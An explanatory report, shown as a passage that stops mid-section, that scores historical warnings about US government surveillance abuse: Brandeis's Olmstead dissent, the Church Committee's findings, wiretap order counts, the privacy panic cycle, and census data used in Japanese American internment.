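# How accurate past warnings about government surveillance abuse have been

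## What counts as a warning, an abuse and a correct prediction

Government surveillance is the monitoring of people's communications, movements or associations by police forces, intelligence agencies and other public bodies. Americans have argued over it since at least the 1920s, when federal agents tapped telephones to enforce Prohibition. Since then, judges, legislators, campaigners and librarians have warned that various surveillance powers would lead to abuse, and officials have usually answered that they would not. Many of those warnings are now old enough to check against what happened.

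Warnings that officials would break the rules, or that a power would spread beyond its original purpose, have mostly come true, though proof often took years to surface. Warnings of political targeting have come true for some tools but not others, and warnings that free government would end remain unconfirmed. For most tools, nobody knows what share of everyday uses was improper. The evidence is mostly American, so it is a limited guide to countries with different courts, police and press.

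A warning here is a public, dated statement that officials will or could misuse a surveillance power or tool, made before anyone had documented the misuse. An assurance is an official claim to the contrary. For example, Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the US director of national intelligence, said in July 2013 that agents checked Americans' phone records "only for a carefully circumscribed purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Intelligence official defends mass gathering of phone data*, 2013).

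A warrant is a judge's written permission for a specific search. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, officers must first show probable cause under oath and describe the place they will search and what they will seize. The FISA court is the secret US court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Metadata means records about a communication, such as numbers, times and durations, without its content. A query is a search of data that an agency already holds, for example by a person's name, phone number or license plate. In the program that Litt was defending, the FBI obtained FISA court orders requiring phone companies to hand over metadata in bulk, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, stored and queried it, according to the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony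 Metadata under Section 215* (2013).

### Five kinds of claim

People who warn about surveillance make at least five kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. The examples below are invented and all concern roadside cameras that read license plates.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability will exist | Cameras will log every car that enters the city | A working system |
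| Officials will break the rules | An officer will look up a former girlfriend's car | A disciplinary case, or an audit log (the system's record of who searched for what, when, and for what stated reason) |
| The power will spread to other purposes | Cameras bought to find stolen cars will help collect unpaid fines | A new policy, or logs that show the new use |
| Officials will turn it on political opponents | Police will list the cars parked outside a rally | Proof that speech or belief was the reason for the search |
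| It will help end free government | Constant tracking will make organized opposition impossible | No agreed test |

A claim about surveillance capability can prove correct even if officials never misuse that capability. Justice Louis Brandeis made such a claim in his dissent in *Olmstead v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1928 wiretapping case, when he wrote that the government might some day reproduce private papers in court "without removing papers from secret drawers". In the same paragraph he quoted the colonial lawyer James Otis, who had said that much lesser intrusions put "the liberty of every man in the hands of every petty officer". Otis's claim is about how officials behave once they have a power, so the two claims can receive different verdicts.

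Other warnings are too vague to classify. The Week's *6 reasons you should, and shouldn't, freak out about the NSA data-mining* quotes a writer in The Atlantic who objected to a permanent database that "practically guarantees eventual abuse". Both a bored analyst breaking the rules and a purge of dissidents would count as that abuse.

### The quarrel over the word "abuse"

Officials tend to use the word "abuse" narrowly. In 2013, press reports that NSA employees had used the agency's tools to spy on love interests came up on a conference call between Litt and reporters. Litt said he was using "abuse" in "a slightly more limited term", according to Common Dreams' *President Obama Claims NSA Has Never Abused Its Authority. That's False* (2013). He meant surveillance for political purposes, or spying on Americans more generally, "as opposed to individual people screwing up".

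The FBI used a different standard for abuse in March 2007, after the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviewed its use of national security letters, which let the bureau demand certain records without going to a judge. Director Robert Mueller called the deficiencies unacceptable, but the FBI stressed that the review had found "no deliberate or intentional misuse of authorities". The inspector general reported no criminal misconduct, but the Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Committed Numerous Violations in Info Requests* noted that he did report "serious misuses" of the letters, including the collection of information that the law did not permit.

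Very little counts as abuse under both definitions. Litt's excludes wilful rule-breaking for private motives, and the FBI's excludes unlawful collection that nobody intended. An official who counted only acts that met both could truthfully report almost no abuse at an agency that broke its rules every week.

Critics define abuse more broadly, including conduct that breaks no rule. The law professor Margo Schlanger argued in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* that the hundreds of people who oversee American intelligence agencies ask "Can we (lawfully) do X?" and, until recently, paid little attention to whether they should. She pointed out that the 1978 surveillance act itself requires the NSA to limit intrusion on Americans only as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. A program can therefore comply fully with the statute and still restrict liberty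 more than its benefits justify.

One official definition from outside the intelligence agencies is closer to the critics' definition. *Understanding Abuse of Federal Programs* (2023), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines abuse as improper or unreasonable behavior, or misuse of a position or authority, judged by what a prudent person would consider reasonable. The behavior doesn't have to be illegal. GAO was writing about matters such as overtime pay and charge cards, not wiretaps, but its example of a government car is a useful comparison. An employee who is allowed to drive the car to work abuses it by taking it on vacation. Whether stopping for dinner on the way home is abuse depends on the agency's rules, which may not cover the case.

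Both definitions are defensible. Counting lawful use as abuse means that almost any warning will prove correct, because even a legislature's open vote to widen a power qualifies. But if only deliberate lawbreaking counts, a government can end abuse by legalizing the conduct. The argument stalled over which definition to use in 2005, when Congress was debating whether to renew the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

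Predictions are easier to score with narrower terms than "abuse". Rule-breaking is any use of a surveillance power that violates the law or the agency's own rules, whatever the motive. Function creep is the lawful spread of a power beyond the purpose used to justify it. Political targeting is surveillance of people because of their speech, beliefs, journalism or opposition, whether or not it is lawful. If someone predicted only "abuse", whoever scores the prediction has to specify which of these occurred.

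### How the scoring works

People who grade predictions can get very different results from the same material. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his forecasts about computing, credit him with 86 percent accuracy. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the list of predictions behind that figure and got 7 percent. Luu gave up on scoring some other well-known futurists because their predictions were too vague.

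Warnings of harm are no easier to grade. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, many of them from a handful of books including Mazur's, and accepted just four. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and later science showed with high confidence that the danger did not exist. The scare over autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine therefore did not count, since no regulator had acted on it. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. They left another third open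 because a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, a caution that matters even more when the activity is secret.

*The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a way of choosing predictions that does not favor famous successes. The research group Arb Research collected 475 files of nonfiction by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and extracted every prediction it could find. It scored each prediction's difficulty on a five-step scale from common knowledge to prescience, and offered to pay critics for corrections. Asimov got about half right and Heinlein about 35 percent.

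The sampling rule for surveillance follows the same idea on a smaller scale. The warnings about each tool come from one or two founding documents, each a dissent, report, letter or testimony in which critics objected while the tool or the law was new. Every checkable claim in a document counts, including the dull ones and the ones that look foolish now, so nobody can pick out only the claims that came true. Some favoritism remains because people tend to preserve and cite the documents that aged well, and one or two texts per tool make a small sample.

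Each claim then gets one of five verdicts:

- Confirmed: good evidence shows that what the speaker predicted happened, with the tool in question.
- Partly confirmed: it happened on a smaller scale, or only some of it did.
- Not confirmed: it had time to happen, investigators had a fair chance to find it, and the evidence does not bear the claim out.
- Averted: a reform or a cancellation stopped it.
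- Not yet testable: too little time has passed, or the records that would settle the matter remain closed.

Assurances face the same scale. An official's promise that nobody will misuse a database scores "not confirmed" once misuse comes to light.

Each case ends with a short table listing the date, the speaker, the claim, the official assurance, the outcome, the year someone documented it, and the verdict. The year of documentation lets readers work out the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a misuse and its public documentation. The verdicts are judgments, so a reader who disagrees with one can reassess it using the claim and the outcome, then redo the count.

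### Where evidence of misuse comes from

Outsiders learn about surveillance from a few kinds of sources, all of them incomplete. Inspectors general can read an agency's own files and count its errors, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General did after Congress told it in 2006 to look for "improper or illegal uses" of two PATRIOT Act powers. But they see only what they set out to review, and they mostly check whether staff followed the rules. Courts can also establish violations, and agencies find it hard to dismiss their opinions. Techdirt's *Stop Letting NSA's Defenders Lie; There Have Been Many Significant Abuses* (2013) recounts the FISA court's finding that the NSA had "so frequently and systematically violated" a critical part of its phone-records rules that this part had never worked. Judges, however, depend on what the parties tell them, and they rule on whether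 surveillance is legal rather than whether it is wise.

Leaks can expose programs that no official meant to reveal, but a leaker has only some of the files, and those may not be typical. In the classic case, antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971, and the files they took led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, the bureau's program of spying on and infiltrating dissident groups. According to Sanchez (2015), that exposure prompted the congressional inquiries that uncovered decades of political abuse under presidents of both parties.

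Public-records requests can get contracts, policies and audit logs from local police departments, but they seldom get records from intelligence agencies. *The Massive Metadata Machine* (Newell, 2014) observed that the government keeps almost all its records on mass foreign-intelligence surveillance classified. Lawsuits can force officials to produce documents and answer under oath, but plaintiffs must first show that the surveillance affected them, which is hard while it stays secret. When the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the bulk collection of phone records, the background in its letter to the judge (*American Civil Liberties Union et al. v. Clapper et al*) began with a story that The Guardian had published on June 5, 2013.

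### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Even if most warnings came true, it does not follow that most surveillance is improper. The hit rate is the share of warnings that came true. The misuse rate is the share of individual uses of a tool that were improper, counting each search or wiretap separately.

Suppose critics make ten predictions about a police database and eight come true, a hit rate of 80 percent. Suppose also that officers run a million searches a year and 1,000 of them are improper, a misuse rate of 0.1 percent. Both figures can be correct because a few documented cases are enough to confirm a prediction that officers will misuse the database.

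A warning that a surveillance tool will be abused is also more likely to come true the more the tool is used. If each search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being improper, independently of the others, the chance of at least one improper search among N searches is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N. That is about 1 percent for 100 searches, about 63 percent for 10,000, and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. A prediction that someone will eventually misuse a large database is therefore very likely to be correct, and it deserves less credit than a prediction about the scale or targets of the misuse.

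A low misuse rate is not reassuring in itself, since 0.1 percent of a million searches a year is still 1,000 improper searches. The misuse rate can also be high. If officials use a secret power only 20 times, and 15 of those uses are against political opponents, the rate is 75 percent.

Weather forecasters track the share of their warnings that turn out to be false alarms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported that no tornado followed 76 percent of US tornado warnings in 2003, but argued that the official measure misstates the true number of false alarms. A hit rate of 80 percent for surveillance critics would not by itself show that they predict better than weather forecasters, because a tornado warning covers a particular area for a short time, while most surveillance warnings have no expiry date and so get many more chances to come true.

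Officials often answer with a different kind of figure, the share of the data that analysts examined. In the speech that the Los Angeles Times covered, Litt conceded that the government gathered phone metadata in bulk but said that "we only look at a tiny fraction of it". That fraction doesn't measure how many of the examinations followed the rules. Finding out requires checking a sample of uses one by one, and for many tools no such check is public. The Century Foundation noted documented cases of agents using databases to spy on lovers or spouses, but added that "we do not know how common this is".

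## Wiretapping from 1928 to 1978

The first wiretapping case to reach the Supreme Court arose from the enforcement of Prohibition. Roy Olmstead led a bootlegging ring in Seattle that sold $176,000 worth of liquor in a bad month. Federal officers tapped the ring's telephone lines in the basement of an office building and in the streets near members' houses, without trespassing on the defendants' property. They listened to eight telephones for nearly five months and filled 775 typewritten pages with notes.

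In June 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the Fourth Amendment covers searches of material things, such as a house or papers, and that officers who only listened had not searched or seized anything, so they needed no warrant. He added that Congress could still pass a law to keep intercepted calls out of federal trials. Wiretapping was already a crime in Washington State, but the majority did not think this made the evidence inadmissible.

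### The predictions in Brandeis's dissent

Brandeis's dissent contains seven checkable claims, four of them about technology. He expected science to give the government ways to spy beyond wiretapping. He thought officials might some day reproduce private papers in court without removing them from their drawers, and expose to a jury "the most intimate occurrences of the home". He also thought psychology might let them explore "unexpressed beliefs, thoughts and emotions".

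Brandeis also wrote that a tap on one man's line taps everyone he calls or who calls him, and picks up even confidential and privileged conversations. He warned that the greatest dangers to liberty come from "men of zeal, well-meaning but without understanding", and that a government that breaks the law breeds contempt for law and invites anarchy. Steiker (2009), in *Brandeis in Olmstead*, argued that this attack on official lawbreaking is the dissent's strongest claim to greatness. As a forecast, though, it is the weakest of his seven claims, because federal officials broke the law for decades afterward and anarchy did not follow.

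Brandeis also quoted a brief in which the telephone companies warned that Taft's rule would expose "the privacies of life of all the people" to agents acting at their own discretion, unrestrained by the courts. They added that making wiretapping a crime would not be enough if judges still accepted the evidence. The government was more reassuring. According to Brandeis's footnotes, it said in its brief that the Treasury's Prohibition Unit disclaimed wiretapping and that the Justice Department "has frowned on it".

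Most of the forecasts about technology held up. In 1954 the Supreme Court denounced the use of a microphone hidden in a defendant's bedroom. Police can now get copies of private papers from the companies that store them, without opening a drawer. Soghoian (2011), in *The Law Enforcement Surveillance Reporting Gap*, called surveillance with the help of such companies routine and estimated that there were probably hundreds of thousands of requests a year. The forecast about reading thoughts has not come true after 98 years.

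### How wiretapping outlived a ban

In early 1928 the attorney general forbade agents of the Bureau of Investigation, the FBI's forerunner, to tap telephones for any reason. *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* (Granick, Toomey and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1931 the Justice Department let agents tap bootlegging syndicates with their superiors' approval, and that by December of that year it had extended the permission beyond bootlegging to any "substantial and serious" crime in exceptional cases.

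Congress appeared to end wiretapping with the Communications Act of 1934, which barred anyone from intercepting a message and divulging it without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court ruled in 1937 that the ban applied to federal agents, and in 1939 it excluded evidence that agents had found by following up on what they overheard. In 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson banned federal wiretapping altogether and called it unethical.

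Jackson's ban lasted about two months. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt told him in a confidential memo that the court's rulings did not apply to national security, and authorized taps on people suspected of subversion. Roosevelt asked Jackson to limit the taps "insofar as possible to aliens". In 1941 Jackson told Congress that wiretapping was legal as long as the government kept the results to itself, because the 1934 act prohibited only divulging what agents heard. The department ran six wiretaps in 1940 and 517 in 1944.

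Jackson warned in 1940 that people in office tend to apply the word "subversive" to anyone who wants to replace them. In the same month as the wiretap memo, Roosevelt's staff asked the FBI to keep the names of citizens who had sent telegrams opposing his defense policy.

In 1946 President Harry Truman approved taps in cases that affected "domestic security" or put lives in danger. Agents started about 300 taps a year in the early 1950s, still without a judge's permission. The telephone companies were right that a criminal statute would not stop wiretapping. If anything, they were too optimistic, because agents kept listening even after the courts threw out the evidence.

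In 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Olmstead's rule in *Katz vs US*, a case about a man who had used a telephone booth. The Court held that electronic eavesdropping is a search even if officers never enter a private space, because the Fourth Amendment protects people rather than places. That year, President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to go further and outlaw all wiretapping except for national security.

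In 1968 Congress chose to regulate wiretapping through Title III of a crime law. Title III requires investigators to show a judge probable cause that a tap will yield evidence of a crime on a fixed list. They must also show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous, and they must try not to record irrelevant conversations. Senators Hart and Long objected that the bill would legitimize a practice that the courts had banned. In 1972 the Supreme Court also required warrants for electronic surveillance in domestic security cases, a ruling that attracted little notice until the Watergate scandal, according to Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019).

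### What the Church Committee found

The public learned how officials had used these powers mainly from a committee that the Senate set up in January 1975 under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe* (Welna, 2015) recounts that leaks to newspapers prompted the inquiry. The committee's staff read the agencies' internal memos and questioned the officials who had run the programs.

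The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The bureau had investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for over 25 years to see whether it had communist ties. A report from the first year of the investigation found that the group tended to "steer clear" of communist activity, and nothing later contradicted that.

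The committee gave many of the programs their first full public account.

| Program | What officials did | Started | Exposed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI mail opening | Opened and photographed at least 130,000 letters in eight cities | 1940 | 1975 | 35 years |
| SHAMROCK (NSA) | Obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies | 1947 | 1975 | 28 years |
| CIA mail opening | Opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters and indexed almost 1.5 million names | 1953 | 1974 | 21 years |
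| COINTELPRO (FBI) | Disrupted political groups, for example with anonymous letters meant to break up marriages | 1956 | 1971 | 15 years |
| Campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. (FBI) | Tapped his telephones, bugged his hotel rooms and tried to discredit him | 1963 | 1975 | 12 years |
| MINARET (NSA) | Searched intercepted messages for the names of Americans, including antiwar protesters | 1967 | 1975 | 8 years |
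| CHAOS (CIA) | Indexed some 300,000 people and kept files on about 7,200 Americans | 1967 | 1974 | 7 years |

The median delay is 15 years. The NSA's military predecessors began SHAMROCK, since the agency was not created until 1952. Some exposures came in stages. In 1969 an FBI agent testified about a tap on King, but the wider campaign remained secret until the committee's hearings. The table includes only programs that someone discovered, so the typical delay for all misuse is probably longer.

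The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. is the clearest example of political targeting with taps and bugs. From late 1963 until his death in 1968, the FBI tried to "neutralize" him as a civil rights leader. It mailed him a recording from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. In early 1968, FBI headquarters justified the campaign partly by saying that King might abandon nonviolence.

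Presidents of both parties also used electronic surveillance for politics. Under John F. Kennedy, the FBI tapped a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a Washington law firm. FBI electronic surveillance provided Johnson with reports on political activity at the 1964 Democratic convention, and wiretaps that Richard Nixon authorized gave the White House information about a Supreme Court justice. Tom Charles Huston, who had coordinated a plan under Nixon to expand illegal spying, said the risk was that the targets would shift from the "kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to anyone with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

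Brandeis's remark about well-meaning zealots fits some of the officials. One witness defended the FBI's mail opening as serving "the greater good, the national security". The former head of the bureau's intelligence division said he had never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was legal. But the remark doesn't fit the CIA officials, who knew that their mail program was illegal and worried mainly about exposure. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and FBI falsely told Nixon, in a document they both signed, that the mail opening had stopped. The remark also doesn't fit the presidents' appetite for political gossip.

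The committee's evidence also limits the case against wiretaps in particular. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83 percent involved informants and only 5 percent involved electronic surveillance. Much of the worst conduct, including the anonymous letters, needed no wiretap. But the sample doesn't measure how often agents misused electronic surveillance.

People had suspected much of this for years. Senator Philip Hart told a hearing in November 1975 that his own relatives had insisted the FBI was doing such things, and that he had assured them they were wrong.

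### Church's warning about the NSA

In August 1975, before the committee's first public hearing on the NSA, Church appeared on the television program *Meet the Press*. He said that the government's ability to intercept messages "at any time could be turned around on the American people", which would leave them no privacy. He added that the technology could make "total tyranny" possible if a dictator ever took over. Common Dreams (2013), which reprinted the remarks, emphasized that they were conditional.

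Church made three claims, which need different tests. One was that the NSA could monitor everything, including telephone calls and telegrams. Three weeks later, Newsweek's *No Place to Hide* (1975) reported that the agency could monitor nearly all overseas telephone calls and most domestic and international printed messages. That is a vast amount, but not "everything", since it leaves out most calls within the country.

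Church also said that officials could turn the capability on Americans. They had already done so through SHAMROCK and MINARET, as the committee revealed that autumn. Because Church led the investigation and had access to secrets, he deserves less credit as a forecaster than an outsider would for the same warning.

His last claim, about tyranny, depends on a dictator taking power. None has, so nobody can say whether resistance would be impossible under one. Such a forecast can justify precautions even if it can never be checked.

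Church wanted the law and outside supervision to restrain the NSA, according to an account of the broadcast in the internet forum post *Frank Church* (2024). Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, officials must generally convince a FISA court judge that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. The 1972 ruling on domestic security had not decided such cases.

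The act addressed Church's second claim, that officials would use the technology against Americans. It did not prevent this permanently. In October 2001 the NSA began a program that bypassed the court, so it would be too generous to say the danger was averted. A statute also could do little to stop a dictator willing to ignore judges.

### Why court-ordered wiretaps stayed rare

The telephone companies' fear for the privacy of "all the people" is a useful test of the critics' accuracy, because it can be checked against the yearly counts that Title III requires the courts to publish. The table gives the number of criminal wiretap orders reported for every year since 1968, with the last digit of the year across the top.

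| Decade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | | | | | | | | | 174 | 301 |
| 1970s | 596 | 816 | 855 | 864 | 728 | 701 | 686 | 626 | 570 | 553 |
| 1980s | 564 | 589 | 578 | 648 | 801 | 784 | 754 | 673 | 738 | 763 |
| 1990s | 872 | 856 | 919 | 976 | 1,154 | 1,058 | 1,149 | 1,186 | 1,329 | 1,350 |
| 2000s | 1,190 | 1,491 | 1,358 | 1,442 | 1,710 | 1,773 | 1,839 | 2,208 | 1,891 | 2,376 |
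| 2010s | 3,194 | 2,732 | 3,395 | 3,576 | 3,554 | 4,148 | 3,168 | 3,813 | 2,937 | 3,225 |
| 2020s | 2,377 | 2,245 | 2,406 | 2,101 | 2,297 | 1,735 | | | | |

The counts through 2018 come from *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a compilation of court data by the privacy group EPIC. The 2019 and 2020 counts come from the Defender Services Office (2021), and the 2022 count comes from The Indiana Lawyer's *Use of wiretap laws changing as civil claims seemingly become more common*. The rest come from the courts' own annual reports, the latest of which is the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

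Criminal wiretapping was far from universal even at its peak of 4,148 orders in 2015. By 2025, orders had fallen 58 percent, to roughly one for every 200,000 Americans. The latest drop is partly an artifact of the Drug Enforcement Administration clearing a backlog of cases in 2024, after which its count fell from 1,157 to 416.

Defenders of Title III can cite a national commission's 1976 review as evidence that the law worked. Most members concluded that the law's procedures had effectively limited the invasion of privacy, but a substantial minority disagreed after seeing the same evidence.

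The case against giving the law much credit is fairly strong. By EPIC's yearly figures, judges approved 73,006 applications from 1968 through 2018 and refused 44. This could mean that prosecutors prepare careful applications, but it hardly suggests that judges blocked much wiretapping. Granick and colleagues found that Congress had amended the list of eligible crimes 31 times. The list at first covered mostly national security and organized crime, and it now includes false statements on passport applications. Appeals courts have also taken a rather loose view of the requirement to try other methods first.

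Wiretaps were scarce before Title III, too. Federal agents started only about 300 a year in the early 1950s, when they didn't need a judge's approval. That figure omits taps by local police, and prosecutors must have found tapping less attractive because federal trials excluded the evidence. Still, cost seems to explain much of the scarcity. Listening to Olmstead's ring took at least six agents, and the average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, even though phone companies now have to build wiretap access into their networks.

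The decline since 2015 does not indicate official restraint either. According to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), investigators encountered encryption in 296 federal wiretaps and could not break it in 269. Spending $90,000 on a wiretap is wasteful if the messages are unreadable, and investigators have other sources, including the company records that Soghoian described.

The counts also understate how much the government hears. The average wiretap intercepted 658 communications in 1977 and 5,989 in 2017. Four large phone companies together reported carrying out three times as many wiretaps as the courts counted. The courts' figures also exclude surveillance under the 1978 act.

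On balance, wiretapping was less widespread than the telephone companies warned, and Title III is probably only part of the reason. The programs that reached huge numbers of people, such as SHAMROCK, copied messages in bulk, so they did not need an agent listening to every line.

### Verdicts

The scoring covers the checkable claims in Brandeis's dissent, including the companies' brief that he quoted, and in Church's August 1975 broadcast. It leaves out two well-known warnings, Jackson's and Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone's 1924 statement that a secret police could become a menace to free government. The Church Committee reprinted both after concluding that they had proved correct, so counting them would bias the score in the critics' favor. Two official assurances appear at the end.

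| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Brandeis | Espionage technology will go beyond wiretaps | None | Hidden microphones, then bulk copying of telegrams | By 1954 | Confirmed |
| 1928 | Brandeis | Officials may reproduce papers without removing them | None | Police get copies from companies that store them | By 2011 | Confirmed |
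| 1928 | Brandeis | Officials may expose intimate life at home to a jury | None | A microphone in a defendant's bedroom | 1954 | Confirmed |
| 1928 | Brandeis | Science may reveal unspoken thoughts | None | No such government tool known | None | Not confirmed |
| 1928 | Brandeis | A tap catches other people's private and privileged calls | None | Taps on King and on a law firm, among others | 1976 | Confirmed |
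| 1928 | Brandeis | Well-meaning zealots pose the greatest danger | None | Zeal, but also political self-interest | 1975–76 | Partly confirmed |
| 1928 | Brandeis | Official lawbreaking will invite anarchy | None | Decades of lawbreaking without anarchy | None | Not confirmed |
| 1928 | Telephone companies | Agents will tap at their own discretion, unrestrained by courts | Justice Department frowns on wiretapping | Decades of taps without warrants | 1941–76 | Confirmed |
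| 1928 | Telephone companies | Making wiretapping a crime will not be enough | Same | Taps continued after the 1934 act | 1941 | Confirmed |
| 1928 | Telephone companies | Wiretapping will expose everyone's private life | Same | At most 4,148 reported criminal orders a year | Yearly since 1968 | Not confirmed |
| 1975 | Church | The NSA can monitor everything | None | Most printed messages and overseas calls | 1975 | Partly confirmed |
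| 1975 | Church | Officials could turn the NSA on Americans | None | SHAMROCK and MINARET | 1975 | Confirmed |
| 1975 | Church | A dictator could use it to impose total tyranny | None | No dictator has taken power | None | Not yet testable |
| 1928 | Government's brief | Assurance: the Justice Department frowns on wiretapping | n/a | The department authorized it in 1931 | By 1976 | Not confirmed |
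| 1968 | Congress | Assurance: wiretaps only for "certain major types of offenses" | n/a | List grew to include passport fraud | By 2018 | Not confirmed |

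## Data banks, hidden microphones and built-in wiretap access, 1940 to 2026

Seven of the 13 warnings about wiretapping came true in full. Wiretapping may be an unusual case, though. *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, a 2015 report by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, argues that most warnings about privacy fail. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Washington think tank that published the report, wrote in its summary that dire warnings about the privacy risks of new technologies "routinely fail to materialize".

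### The privacy panic cycle

ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* divides the cycle into four stages. At first, few people use a technology and few worry about it. Then privacy activists raise the alarm, and reporters and politicians spread it until fear peaks. Fear declines as consumers try the technology and see its uses. Finally, most people stop worrying.

Castro and McQuinn's three historical cases are the portable camera of the late 1800s; the transistor, which made tiny hidden microphones possible; and the RFID tag, a radio chip that identifies goods at short range. They concluded that officials should act on clear harm and ignore speculation. They argued that needless fear itself does harm, and blamed privacy worries for the refusal of 7 in 10 consumers to consider using Google Glass, a head-mounted computer, and partly for delays to smart meters and electronic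 identification.

One weakness of the privacy panic cycle is that it tracks public fear rather than misuse. According to ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015), the last stage begins when the vast majority of consumers no longer believe the activists. Consumers can judge a camera by using it, which they can't do with a secret program. The FBI opened mail for decades before the public found out, so a chart of public anxiety would not have shown it.

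Most of the cases also involve consumer products. At ITIF's launch event, all the panelists agreed that government uses of technology need more care. One panelist, Adam Thierer, had argued in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) that education and adaptation usually work better than early regulation. He liked the report, but in his review for Technology Liberation Front, *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015), he criticized it for not defining what harm would be serious enough to justify alarm.

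Another reply is that fears fade partly because people act on them. *Panic in Privacy City* (Henwood, 2015), a post for New Zealand's privacy commissioner, argued that warnings help to shape laws and designs. All three historical cases offer some support for this. In 1903, New York banned using people's pictures in advertisements without their consent. Title III, the 1968 wiretapping law, made it a crime to sell devices designed mainly for secret eavesdropping. The State Department added shielding and an electronic lock to passports with radio chips after the public objected to its first design.

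The warning about the transistor is also a poor example of a false alarm, since FBI agents hid microphones in Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms. But Henwood's reply can be taken too far. If every warning that doesn't come true gets credit for preventing the harm, no warning can ever be wrong, so a warning should get credit only where there is evidence that it changed something.

### The 1940 census

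In early 1940 Senator Charles Tobey of New Hampshire led a revolt against new census questions, especially those about income and mortgages. "Stalin and Hitler may play the game that way, but not in free America," he said, according to Time. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the revolt as "Politics!", according to Cosgrove's history for Life magazine's website.

The 1929 census act seemed to protect respondents. The Census Bureau could use their answers only for statistics, and only its sworn employees could read individual forms. The act also provided that "in no case" could anyone use the information to the detriment of the person it described.

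The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found in government archives that officials were already trying to undo this protection before the count began. Their *Discussion* (2006) reports that the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a bill in late 1939 to open individual forms to the FBI and other agencies. The census director, who feared that people would stop answering, got the bill dropped. He had to retire in early 1941, and within days his successor, J.C. Capt, began working to lift the restriction. Capt backed a bill that stalled in the House, then proposed an executive order a few days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. He succeeded in March 1942 with an amendment to the Second War Powers Act that allowed the commerce secretary to give census records to any agency for use in the war.

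The bureau had started helping the army before the law changed. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission on the wartime internment, the writer Raymond Okamura reported that a senior census official reached the army's San Francisco headquarters on February 27, 1942. The bureau prepared special tabulations of where Japanese Americans lived. The War Department's report called the census the "most important single source of information" available before the army removed some 120,000 people from their homes and imprisoned them. Tom Clark, a Justice Department official who later joined the Supreme Court, remembered a census official showing him how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block.

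Okamura argued that these tabulations violated the 1929 act. Vincent Barabba, the census director in 1980, replied that the act protected identifiable individuals and didn't cover statistics about groups. No court has settled the question. The tabulations were still clearly function creep, because people had given their answers for a population count.

The Census Bureau said for decades that it had never handed over names. In its publicity for the 1960 and later censuses, it boasted of refusing the War Department's request for them. In 2007, Anderson and Seltzer produced memos that contradicted the denials. Scientific American's *Confirmed* (2007) reported that in August 1943 the treasury secretary asked for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and that the bureau complied within seven days. The official reason was a threat against Roosevelt,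 made 17 months earlier by a man who had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia.

Seltzer suspected from the speed of the response that such requests were routine, but the researchers found no similar lists for other places. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, pointed out that the disclosure was legal under the 1942 act. It became public after 64 years, nearly twice the longest delay among the programs the Church Committee exposed.

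Tobey was right to distrust the census. He worried about the questions on income and mortgages, but the documented harm came from the answers about race.

### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale asked the government to gather its statistical records in one national data center. Kraus, a Census Bureau employee, reports in the history *Statistical Déjà Vu* (2013) that 20 agencies then held over 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Edgar Dunn, the consultant who reviewed the plan, considered linking records "the paramount need". To find out whether job training raises wages, for example, a researcher has to match each trainee with their later earnings. But linking a person's records across agencies also creates a dossier on that person.

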